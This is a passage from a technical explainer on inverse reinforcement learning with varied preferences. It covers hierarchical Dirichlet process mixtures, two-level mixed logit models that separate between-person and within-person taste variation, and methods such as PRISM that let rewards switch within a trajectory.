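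A sampler for this model relabels one trajectory at a time, choosing type k with probability proportional to

(nᵢₖ + κρₖ) P(τᵢⱼ | wₖ)

where nᵢₖ counts that person's other trajectories of type k. Suppose nine of someone's trajectories are of type 1, and the tenth has two lefts and three rights. With κ = 1 and equal shares, the person's other trajectories favour type 1 by 9.5 to 0.5, or 19 to 1. The tenth trajectory favours type 2 by only 7 to 3, so it will probably keep the label of the others. Lena's two shifts would still get different labels, because the evidence from each is far stronger. The model thus removes many chance splits without forbidding real ones.

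The number of types also doesn't have to be fixed in advance here. In a hierarchical Dirichlet process, the population distribution G is drawn from DP(α, G₀), and each person's distribution is drawn from DP(κ, G). Since G is discrete, people share the same set of rewards but draw from it in different proportions. As κ goes to 0 or infinity, the model again reduces to one of the two ordinary mixtures.

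Estimating κ requires at least two trajectories each from a good number of people, because κ drops out of the likelihood when each person has only one. Estimating one person's proportions requires many more trajectories from that person. If a driver follows type 1 on 80 per cent of shifts, an estimate of this proportion from ten perfectly labelled shifts has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If the shifts are five-decision trajectories from the 0.7 and 0.3 types, some labels will be wrong, and correcting for them raises the standard error to about 21 points.

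These proportions are different from the class probabilities in a tied model. The tied model's two-to-one odds for Lena express uncertainty about which single type she has, and they don't mean that she wants the toll road two days in three.

### Letting tastes vary around a personal mean

A person's wishes may also drift a little from day to day without falling into distinct types. Economists describe this with a mixed logit, a softmax choice model in which the weights vary randomly. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, set out a version with two levels. With a trajectory in place of a single choice, it reads

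μᵢ ~ Normal(ζ, B), then wᵢⱼ ~ Normal(μᵢ, W)

where μᵢ is the person's average weights, B measures how much people differ from one another, and W measures how much one person varies between trajectories. If W is zero, each person has a single reward. If B is zero, knowing who produced a trajectory is no help. There are no types to count.

Separating B from W takes a lot of data. In *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2011) simulated 31 forms of variation and ran more than 16,000 estimations. With large enough samples, every method could recover differences between people. When tastes also varied within a person, only the most computationally intensive method adequately separated the two kinds of variation. Hess and Train conclude that such models may need considerably more data than analysts commonly assume. An IRL study with 20 people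 will therefore probably have difficulty separating B from W, although a long trajectory contains more information than one choice.

Ignoring the variation within people can bias estimates. In simulations by Becker and colleagues, when this variation was twice as large as the variation between people, the simpler model's estimate of the average taste for large cars was 10 per cent too low, while the model with both levels was off by 1 per cent.

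The case for the larger model is weaker if the aim is prediction. In *On the usefulness of mixed logit models*, Krüger, Bierlaire and Daziano (2020) found that it predicted individual choices no significantly better than a model with variation only between people, and took ten or more times the computation. This held even when tastes varied strongly within a person and each person made many choices. Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models*, but reported at least seven times the computation. Becker and colleagues also found little difference in simulations where variation was twice as large within people as between them. The average probability of the chosen option was 0.540 for the larger model and 0.535 for the simpler one.

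A likely reason is that next week's deviation from the personal mean is random. Knowing the typical size of these deviations makes a forecast suitably cautious but doesn't help predict their direction. The same limit applies to personal proportions over types, unless a person's switches follow something the analyst can observe in advance. So the reason to fit either model is to describe people accurately, for instance to avoid classifying someone who switches between types as a stable type.

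### Rewards that change within a trajectory

All these models assume one reward per episode. This assumption can be tested by cutting each trajectory in half and applying the first check to the halves. If two halves of the same trajectory agree no more often than halves of different trajectories by the same person, the boundaries between episodes are probably only weakly related to changes of reward. Halves of one trajectory cover different places, so the comparison should match their starting states where possible.

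If rewards change within episodes, the unit of clustering has to be smaller than a trajectory. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How apply the Chinese restaurant process to individual decisions. Each cluster has a subgoal, which in the simplest case is a single state that carries all the reward. The candidate subgoals are the states the demonstrator visited. The model doesn't use the order of the decisions, so its prior makes neighbouring decisions no more likely to share a subgoal than distant ones.

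Other methods model the order in which rewards follow one another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* learns several rewards together with the probability of moving from one to another in each state, then finds the most likely division of a trajectory into segments. Trajectory-level clustering of the kind Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use is a special case of this method. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the next intention depends only on the current one. Sheng and colleagues replace this rule with a small recurrent neural network that summarizes the trajectory so far, so it can represent switches caused by accumulated frustration or thirst.

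They tested the network, called PRISM, on 238 trajectories of 500 steps, cut from records of ten thirsty mice that explored a maze for seven hours. It found three intentions, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out data it scored −0.65, against −0.73 for an earlier method that also uses the mouse's history. However, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so this score may be too high if the test used the same input.

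All the mice share the same three rewards and the same switching network, so PRISM has no separate parameters for a mouse that spends more time exploring than the others. To find out whether individuals differ, an analyst would have to compare the inferred intentions mouse by mouse or give each mouse its own switching tendencies.
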